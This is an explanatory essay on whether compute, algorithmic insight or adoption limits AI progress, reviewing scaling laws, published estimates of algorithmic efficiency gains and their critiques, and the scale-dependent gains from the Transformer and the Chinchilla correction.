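# What limits the pace of AI progress: compute, algorithmic insight or adoption

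## How a new algorithm turns into a more capable model

Most of today's prominent AI systems, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network over a huge body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Developers get a better model by training with more computing power or by finding better algorithms and data. Either way, someone has to make the change work at full scale, and it matters outside the laboratory only once people use the result.

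Forecasters disagree about whether compute, algorithmic insight or adoption sets the pace of AI progress. The disagreement matters most if AI systems take over AI research. A large supply of automated researchers could speed progress enormously if good ideas are scarce, but much of their labour would be idle if chips are scarce. A third possibility is that adoption lags behind both. Adoption here can mean adoption by developers, when a company uses an innovation to train a leading model, or adoption by users, when firms and people put AI systems to work.

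### Compute and what it buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. For language models, a good estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4N, for a total of 6N per token. The estimate leaves out operations that depend on how much text the model reads at once, which add little for large models reading short passages. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion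 training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose N and D so that the model's error is as low as possible while 6ND equals that budget (*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, 2024).

This error is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, model size and data grow. In the basic version, L(C) = L∞ + a/C^α, where L∞ is a floor that loss cannot go below however much compute is used, a is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and got an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Developers trust the trend enough to plan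 with it because it held over eight orders of magnitude. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such a law is a local empirical fit, with slopes that differ between experimental set-ups.

Loss measures how well a model predicts, not how useful it is, so analysts compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. This lets analysts compare models released years apart, even after the older tests have become too easy.

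A better algorithm reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method needs only a third as much, its compute-efficiency gain is three. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, measured against the methods of some reference year. A developer who quadruples training compute and also adopts the new method has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute. The model should be about as capable as one trained by the old method with twelve times the original compute. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies that this would lower loss by about 12%.

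The multiplication is convenient but slightly oversimplified, because it assumes that the method saves the same factor at every model size. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI on software progress adds another exception, distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it doesn't let a developer go beyond the best existing model at the same compute, so its "gain" is not really extra compute in the sense the definition suggests.

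### From idea to use

An algorithmic improvement begins with an insight and at first requires little besides time. It can still fail if it comes too early. Epoch AI's essay gives two examples, training on human feedback and training models to reason at length before they answer. Both would plausibly have been wasted effort on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

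Researchers next train small models with and without the change and compare them. This uses experiment compute, the computing power spent on trying out ideas. Small tests can mislead in both directions. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers may also drop an idea that would have helped only in a large model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which an algorithm doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. A team that tested only at the smaller scale would see a modest gain. Researchers therefore need to test at many scales and fit a curve to the results, and the larger tests use far more compute than the first one.

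A method that survives still has to run on thousands of chips at once, which takes engineering labour. Chips never reach their theoretical peak speed, because they wait for data and for one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, got between 15% and 35% of peak in pre-training, the first, general phase of training. On 10,000 chips of the type they considered, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 33 days at 35% and 78 days at 15%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers must work to keep utilisation high as clusters grow. Efficiency figures don't capture that work, because they count operations and not the days or dollars it took to perform them.

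Then the developer commits to a large run, which takes training compute and a lot of money. This step can also fail. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a very large model that disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's view, but it fits with GPT-5 later breaking the pattern in which each GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the last.

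Large final training runs take up a small part of AI companies' spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that are never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The estimates also have wide error bars. Still, the final-run share is small at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and the other two spent less than $220 million each.

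A developer that adopts another's innovation has to repeat part of this work. Even if it understood the innovation on the day of release, it would need a new training run, for which Epoch AI suggests a working figure of three months, and it must also find out which details matter. One would expect followers to skip most of the experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax somewhat fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, so the question remains open. Both companies still seem to need experiments of their own, even when they copy.

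Adoption by users takes money and more chips, because a model performs computation every time it answers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and serving its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). When capacity runs short, service gets worse. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three occasions when attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code, its programming agent, perform worse, once for over a month. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Customers compete with researchers for the same chips, although their payments help to buy more.

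### Why the binding limit moves

The binding limit is the input whose increase would speed progress most while the others stay fixed. Model size and data give the simplest case. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls predictably as long as the two grow together, and that returns diminish when either stands still. In their fits, a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. A developer with a big model and little text should therefore look for text, since extra parameters would go undertrained. Once the text has arrived, size may become the constraint again. (Later research changed the recommended ratio, but not this logic.)

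According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year. The growth has come from using more chips in parallel, better chips and longer training runs, and at least two of these face limits.

The length of training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend would reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). After that, developers who want to keep up the pace must add chips faster. But OpenAI's total computing power already roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5 times a year. A leading laboratory can outgrow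 the market for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which the chip industry's total output would limit them more than their own finances. How much this would slow research depends partly on how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution.

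Public figures for training compute have become scarce, and few frontier models of 2026 have one. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Some published estimates for closed models are inferred from performance. Epoch AI derived its figure for Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores, for example, and labels it low-precision. Using such an estimate to calculate how much compute contributed to capability is circular.

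The fivefold trend is better established for the early 2020s than for the present. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, yet Epoch AI's essay on software progress argues that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably mainly because of better data. If that is right, the size of the final training run was not the limit on progress in that period, but experiment compute may well have been.

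### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

In an early attempt to estimate what drove progress in image classification, Epoch AI attributed about 45% to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. It used a Shapley decomposition, which compares an older model with a newer one, swaps in the newer model's inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages each input's contribution.

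The essayist Gwern Branwen, who sees progress in deep learning as a product of compute, data and trial and error, objected to drawing causal conclusions from such a split. The split comes from comparing old and new algorithms on old and new hardware, which does not show what would have happened if hardware had stood still. Researchers found the new algorithms by running experiments that cheaper hardware made possible. Had graphics cards stayed at their 2011 level, he argued, most of the later inventions would not just have arrived at half the speed, because people would have had no way to tell good ideas from bad and would have spent their effort on small hand-made tweaks. On this view, the 45% attributed to compute is a lower bound.

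One reply is that researchers mostly find algorithms in many small runs, so halting the very largest runs would leave algorithmic progress largely intact. Denain and Wu's figures partly support both sides. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to things other than final runs. Not all of that paid for experiments, but it is still evidence against the idea that algorithms come from thought alone. It also suggests that research depends more on the total supply of chips than on the size of the biggest run. Historical data can't settle the question, because developers nearly always train with the methods and budgets typical of their year and hardly ever spend a modern budget on a decade-old algorithm.

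Even if experiments were free, it would also be hard to divide credit between algorithms and compute, because the benefit of a method can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports scaling experiments in which the efficiency gain from one major change of architecture grew with training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method triples efficiency at today's scale and multiplies it by six at four times today's compute. A developer who adopts it and quadruples compute gets 24 times the effective compute. The method alone would have given a factor of three and the compute alone a factor of four, which multiply to twelve. The remaining factor of two comes from doing both, so any rule for assigning it to the method or the compute is a convention.

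## Measuring algorithmic progress against compute

One narrow measure of algorithmic progress is how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same level of performance. To estimate this, researchers need a release date, a performance score and a compute estimate for many past models. They can then track the least compute any model has needed to reach a chosen level, or fit an equation to all the models. Both methods give a factor by which the compute requirement falls each year.

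Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of under 2 to about 60. Poor data explain some of the spread, but researchers have also measured different things under the same name.

### Early tests on image recognition

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-implemented 15 open-source image classifiers to measure how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. They compared the models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. As Epoch AI notes, it halved about every 16 months, which is a fall by a factor of roughly 1.7 each year.

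However, AlexNet's accuracy was an arbitrary target, and Epoch AI showed that choosing a different one could change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold. Newer algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because an old model can reach it with somewhat more compute. But an old model might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, and nearly all the progress would then be attributed to algorithms.

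Working at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted an equation based on scaling laws to about a hundred image classifiers. They found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year. Their 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it includes OpenAI's estimate of 16. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the method as, in effect, averaging over many thresholds. The method needs a lot of data, which researchers seldom have, and it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

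### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered over 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. Around 231 of the models had the necessary information, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection long used in research.

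They started from a scaling law with separate terms for model size N and training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again a floor on the loss L, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. (They left E out of the main fit because their data could not pin it down, and including it barely changed the result.) Then they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

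N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A model from a later year therefore counts as having more parameters and text than it really has, and the fit determines how much more. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′.

In the central estimates, one year of progress lowered the data term of the loss by about 3.5%. Because the fitted exponent β was only 0.040, a developer with unchanged methods would have needed about 2.5 times as much text for the same reduction. A year of progress was also equivalent to having about 6% more parameters, a much smaller gain. Multiplying the two factors gives a 2.6-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given performance. The published median, which comes from repeating the fit on resampled data, is similar, with compute halving every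 8.4 months, or falling by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 6.3 a year.

The estimate of total progress is more robust than the separate estimates for data efficiency and parameter efficiency. Neither yearly gain differs significantly from zero, but when one comes out higher the other comes out lower, so the sum stays positive. Ho and colleagues also compared about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that predicted best gave a median halving time, the time for the compute needed to reach a given performance to fall by half, of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. As a cruder check, they looked up how much compute later models used to match GPT-2 and two other well-known models, and found halving times between 6 and 15 months.

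Over the whole period, compute contributed more than algorithms. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. In a Shapley analysis, scaling up models and data accounts for 60–95% of the performance gains and algorithms account for 5–40%. The 22,000-fold figure is only rough, since no pair of models in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

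### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues' equation assigns all laboratories the same software quality in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is implausible and that the error may not average out. Laboratories test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use, so algorithm quality influences the scale of the run.

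The bias could go either way. The estimate of algorithmic progress would be too low if the companies with the best methods also collect the most data, because the fit would attribute some of the effect of their methods to the data. It would be too high if companies with better methods gather less data because they can succeed without it, since data would then look less useful than it is. In Whitfill's simulations, with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data size and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

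Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the rate may be overstated about ninefold. If so, the compute needed for a given performance would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.1 times a year.

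That is probably too low. Whitfill himself stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues think the cause is the range of model sizes in their data. The direct comparisons with GPT-2 don't use the exponent, and they still show compute requirements falling quickly. Even *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which is sceptical of exponential efficiency claims, reports that the nanochat project matches GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost. Over six or seven years, that means the cost fell by a factor of between 2.5 and 3 a year, and cheaper chips explain only part of the fall. The objection does mean that the published interval is too narrow, because it covers sampling error but not this kind of bias.

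### Estimates from benchmark scores

Text prediction says little about reasoning or programming, so later researchers turned to benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the common capability scale described earlier and relates it to training compute by a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability improves with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, the researchers estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe. Only three families were usable, all from Meta's LLaMA series with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. By this estimate, matching one year's rise in b with an old recipe would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

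The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on k, a slope estimated from twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone would give a rate of 4× per year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone would give 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the rate to about 2.7× per year, but this figure is biased downwards because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope includes some of the effect of the recipes.

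The same numbers give a rough breakdown of recent progress. Record capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which b, the contribution of algorithms and data, supplied about 0.3. Fivefold annual growth in training compute, the trend Epoch AI reports, would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. The two add up to roughly the observed total, with compute contributing slightly less than algorithms and data. Compute contributed more in Ho and colleagues' data, but the difference does not necessarily mean that the sources of progress have changed. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model reasons and acts, raises benchmark scores, and the older study deliberately excluded it. The uncertainty is also large enough that b could account for anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of the rise.

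MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper returns to the simpler method of tracking the least compute used to reach each level of performance, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on an average with subjective weights.

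The trend lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which xAI used a great deal of compute to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. A critic in the comments suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model accounted for the whole result. Removing both lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the spread suggested that the method was unreliable. The critic and the post's author were closer than their argument suggested, with forecasts for the following year that implied reductions of about 13-fold and 20-fold respectively.

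### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's figure describes catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. This rate is fairly easy to observe, and it affects how soon smaller companies or malicious groups can train a model like today's best.

Frontier progress is the amount by which better algorithms raise the best available capability for a given supply of compute. Developers rarely spend modern budgets on old methods, so researchers usually can't observe what those methods would have achieved. Instead, they can train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, or estimate a slope like k.

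Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. But if returns to compute diminish steeply at the frontier, a better algorithm could save the leader an enormous amount of compute. Returns diminish this way for loss, but it is unclear whether they do on practical tasks.

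The frontier rate matters more than the catch-up rate for the question of what limits AI progress. It bears on whether a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep advancing through ideas alone, and it feeds into the estimates of returns to research (r) used in forecasts of runaway growth. A 60-fold catch-up rate doesn't show that such a laboratory could get 60 times as much from its chips next year. The sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is closer to the frontier rate because it is based on record-setting models and excludes those known to have learned from a larger model.

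Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, later gave a best guess for Epoch AI that algorithmic progress is about 10-fold a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says his guess might change from day to day. His main reason for believing progress is fast is that quite different methods give similar estimates, of several-fold a year. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but does far worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. This comparison implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

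| Estimate | Models compared | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Epoch AI, vision study | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Record-setting language models, mainly from 2023 on | 6× | 1–50× |
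| MIRI, catch-up only | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16–60×; overall view 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement based on the literature | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Some are 95% statistical intervals, the last two are 80% intervals based on personal judgement, and the one for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* spans results from different model families.

### Missing compute, post-training and test scores

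All the benchmark-based estimates need figures for training compute, which leading companies rarely disclose, and the gaps are not random. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level in MIRI's data, and plausibly used less compute, but it was excluded because there was no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have made the line for that level less steep. Errors in the remaining figures also bias the results, because the method selects the lowest-compute model at each level. A model whose compute is underestimated can therefore set the trend, whereas an overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of MIRI's analysis put algorithmic progress at 200 times a year because the database contained wrong figures for a couple of models.

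Post-training distorts the measurements in a different way, because the later studies use scores that include its benefits but compute figures that mostly cover pre-training. MIRI judges the omission harmless for most of the models it studies because it believes their post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. This doesn't hold for Grok 4 and other models with heavy post-training. There is also little data to replace the missing figures. Epoch AI lists estimated gains of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training techniques, about 10 times for the first reasoning models, and an informal figure of 3 times a year from Anthropic, given without any reasoning.

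Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use. MIRI's sanity check illustrates this with two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed for a given score falls around 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes many more tokens before it answers, at a similar price per token, so it costs more to run. The improvement would be smaller if measured by the total cost of completing a task.

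Developers may also tune their models to the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which large laboratories publish results with ten on which they don't. Models came out 0.12 capability units higher on the publicised ones, which is under three months of progress at the usual pace, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and tuning for a whole type of task, such as competition mathematics, would raise scores in both groups. Ho thinks tuning should make one slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, which seems about right.

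### Better data and distillation

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold each year, as the high estimates suggest, the methods used in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be nearly a million times as efficient as those used in GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet both models use broadly similar networks, and it is hard to point to changes in the algorithms that would explain such a large gain.

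One explanation is that most of the gain came from better data. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho credits the best version of this argument to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages, but they now filter the text, adjust the mixture, and add synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

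Distillation can produce especially large reductions in training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of a model called BERT with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of BERT's training compute. Comparing the two as if they had been trained independently would show an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Synthetic data written by a larger model raises the same problem, because the compute estimate for the new model normally leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

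*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year without distilled models and fivefold with them, a difference well within the error. If distillation were behind most of the measured progress, excluding those models should have lowered the estimate substantially, so the result is evidence against that claim. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies seldom disclose distillation and some models left in the sample may also have been distilled. Ho thinks there is some chance that o3, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2025, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

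A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* describes a case that involved no distillation or synthetic data. Gopher, a language model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, using about a tenth of their compute. The commenter found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that obviously explained the gap, but careful selection of ordinary text might explain it. The case also supports Whitfill's objection, because the older model could not have been ten times as efficient if software quality depended only on the year.

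The 2024 language-model study fits the data explanation only loosely. Most of the efficiency gain it measured was a reduced need for training text. Ho and colleagues say their equation cannot separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text, and Ho has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift the gain from data to parameters.

Better data can't explain all of the progress. The classifiers in OpenAI's ImageNet test learned from the same set of photographs, so the 44-fold reduction in compute must have come from better networks and training methods. But efficiency rose only 1.7 times a year in vision, compared with 10 times a year in recent language models. Better data probably explains a good part of that gap, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the measured gain to a few methods whose benefits grow with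 compute. Ho gives weight to both explanations but isn't convinced that either fully accounts for the numbers.

If data accounts for much of the gain, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for what these studies measure. A company can get some of that progress by paying experts to write and grade examples, and some by running a large model to generate text. Neither requires a new algorithm, and the final model's compute figure doesn't include the compute used to generate the text.

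## The Transformer and Chinchilla: gains that grow with scale

Better data explains a good part of the measured progress, but developers have also changed the networks themselves and how they divide compute between model size and training text. Two changes seem to have mattered far more than the rest. One is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The other is a 2022 correction to the rule for choosing a model's size, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it. Both reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs, so it is hard to credit the gains to insight alone.

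### From recurrent networks to the Transformer

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary after each one. The usual type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design with adjustable gates that control what stays in the summary. Information from early in a long passage still tended to fade, and the network had to finish the 499th token before it could start on the 500th.

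Attention eased the first problem. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built a translation network that could use every word of the source sentence each time it produced a new word, giving most weight to the relevant ones. It still processed the sentence with recurrent layers. Google's translation service combined LSTMs with attention in 2016, so the Transformer's main component was already in commercial use when *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) showed that the recurrent layers were unnecessary.

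In a Transformer, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The network compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. Within a layer, the result for one token doesn't depend on the results for the others, so a computer can process a whole training passage at once as a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips were already very good at. An LSTM has to process 1,000 tokens in 1,000 steps, one after another, which leaves much of a chip idle unless it processes many texts at once. The Transformer's drawback is that doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons.

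The Transformer's first tests took little compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and it beat every published system at translating English into German. Even the smaller model outscored Google's LSTM system, with what they estimated was about a seventh of the training compute.

Developers took about a year to adopt the Transformer. ELMo, a prominent language model from early 2018, still used LSTMs, but OpenAI released its first GPT model, a Transformer, that June, and Google's BERT followed in October. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also Transformers, and nearly all leading language models since then have been too. A university laboratory could have afforded the original experiment, so a shortage of compute probably didn't delay the idea or its early spread.

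### The Chinchilla correction

Once developers had settled on Transformers, they had to decide how large to make them. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. Under their rule, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

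Large models of the next two years broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about the same amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were too big for their data. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The results showed that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. With ten times the compute, the model and its training text should therefore each be 3.2 times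 as large.

They tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, training it took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, against 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%. It also needed much less compute to run, because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

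The benefit of the correction depends on scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives a formula for it. The derivation starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For any compute budget, the loss formula predicts the loss of a model with the size and data that the 2020 rule recommends, and how much compute a well-balanced model would need to match it. By this calculation, following the 2020 rule wastes almost nothing at 10^19 operations, but takes about 1.2 times the necessary compute at 10^20, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than nine times at 2 × 10^23. Gopher's penalty was smaller because it had more text than the strict rule would have given it. The formula implies that a well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute.

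Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments in the range where the two rules need about the same compute, so nothing in their results would have looked wasteful. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest fixed budget was 3 × 10^21 operations, over a hundred times the compute of the biggest Transformer in the 2017 paper but only half a percent of Chinchilla's. Few organisations had enough compute to run the experiments behind this insight.

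Researchers could perhaps have found the error without more compute. It was later traced to the small size of the 2020 models, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a warm-up phase that was the same length in every run. A careful team could have noticed the last two in small experiments.

Developers quickly adopted the correction and then deliberately exceeded it. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, frontier models now train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. This wastes some training compute but produces a smaller model, which needs less compute during later reinforcement learning and each time someone uses it.

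### Rebuilding the historical gain from its parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team based mainly at MIT tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They put older components back into a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

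Most components made little difference. The two largest efficiency gains were 1.87-fold each. One came from moving a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, and the other from replacing stochastic gradient descent, an older method of adjusting parameters, with AdamW. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%. The researchers noticed that papers introducing an innovation usually reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

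The gains didn't multiply either. The separate tests implied that restoring four old components together would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but the measured factor was 1.33 (or 2.7 when the team compared individual training curves). An old component may work worse inside a new design than it did in its original network. Analysts who multiply published gains together will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

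At this small scale, the modern Transformer was only 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying this by estimates from the literature for better data (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token (2×), gives a total of about 60. Ho and colleagues' figure is more than 350 times as large.

The team then trained both kinds of network on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 11 million for LSTMs, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The LSTM fell further behind as the models improved, and it needed 26 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss of 4.4. A "retro" Transformer with the four older components stayed roughly the same distance behind the modern one at every size, so the widening gap came from the move away from recurrence.

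To turn these slopes into a historical gain, the team took a typical training budget for each year from a trend line through Epoch AI's list of notable models. That line is well below the largest training runs. At its 2023 value, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the fitted curves give a factor of 725 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers sized by the 2020 rule. Chinchilla rebalancing adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else the team included adds 2.6. In the paper's 2025 version, these multiply to 6,930. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first two account for 89% of the total, and the Transformer alone accounts for about three-quarters. For 2025, when the trend reaches 2 × 10^23 operations, the total rises to 21,400 and the first two account for 91% of it.

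The 6,930-fold gain is about a third of Ho and colleagues' estimate. A threefold gain from better data would close the gap almost exactly, but both totals are too uncertain for the match to be much evidence that better data explains the gap.

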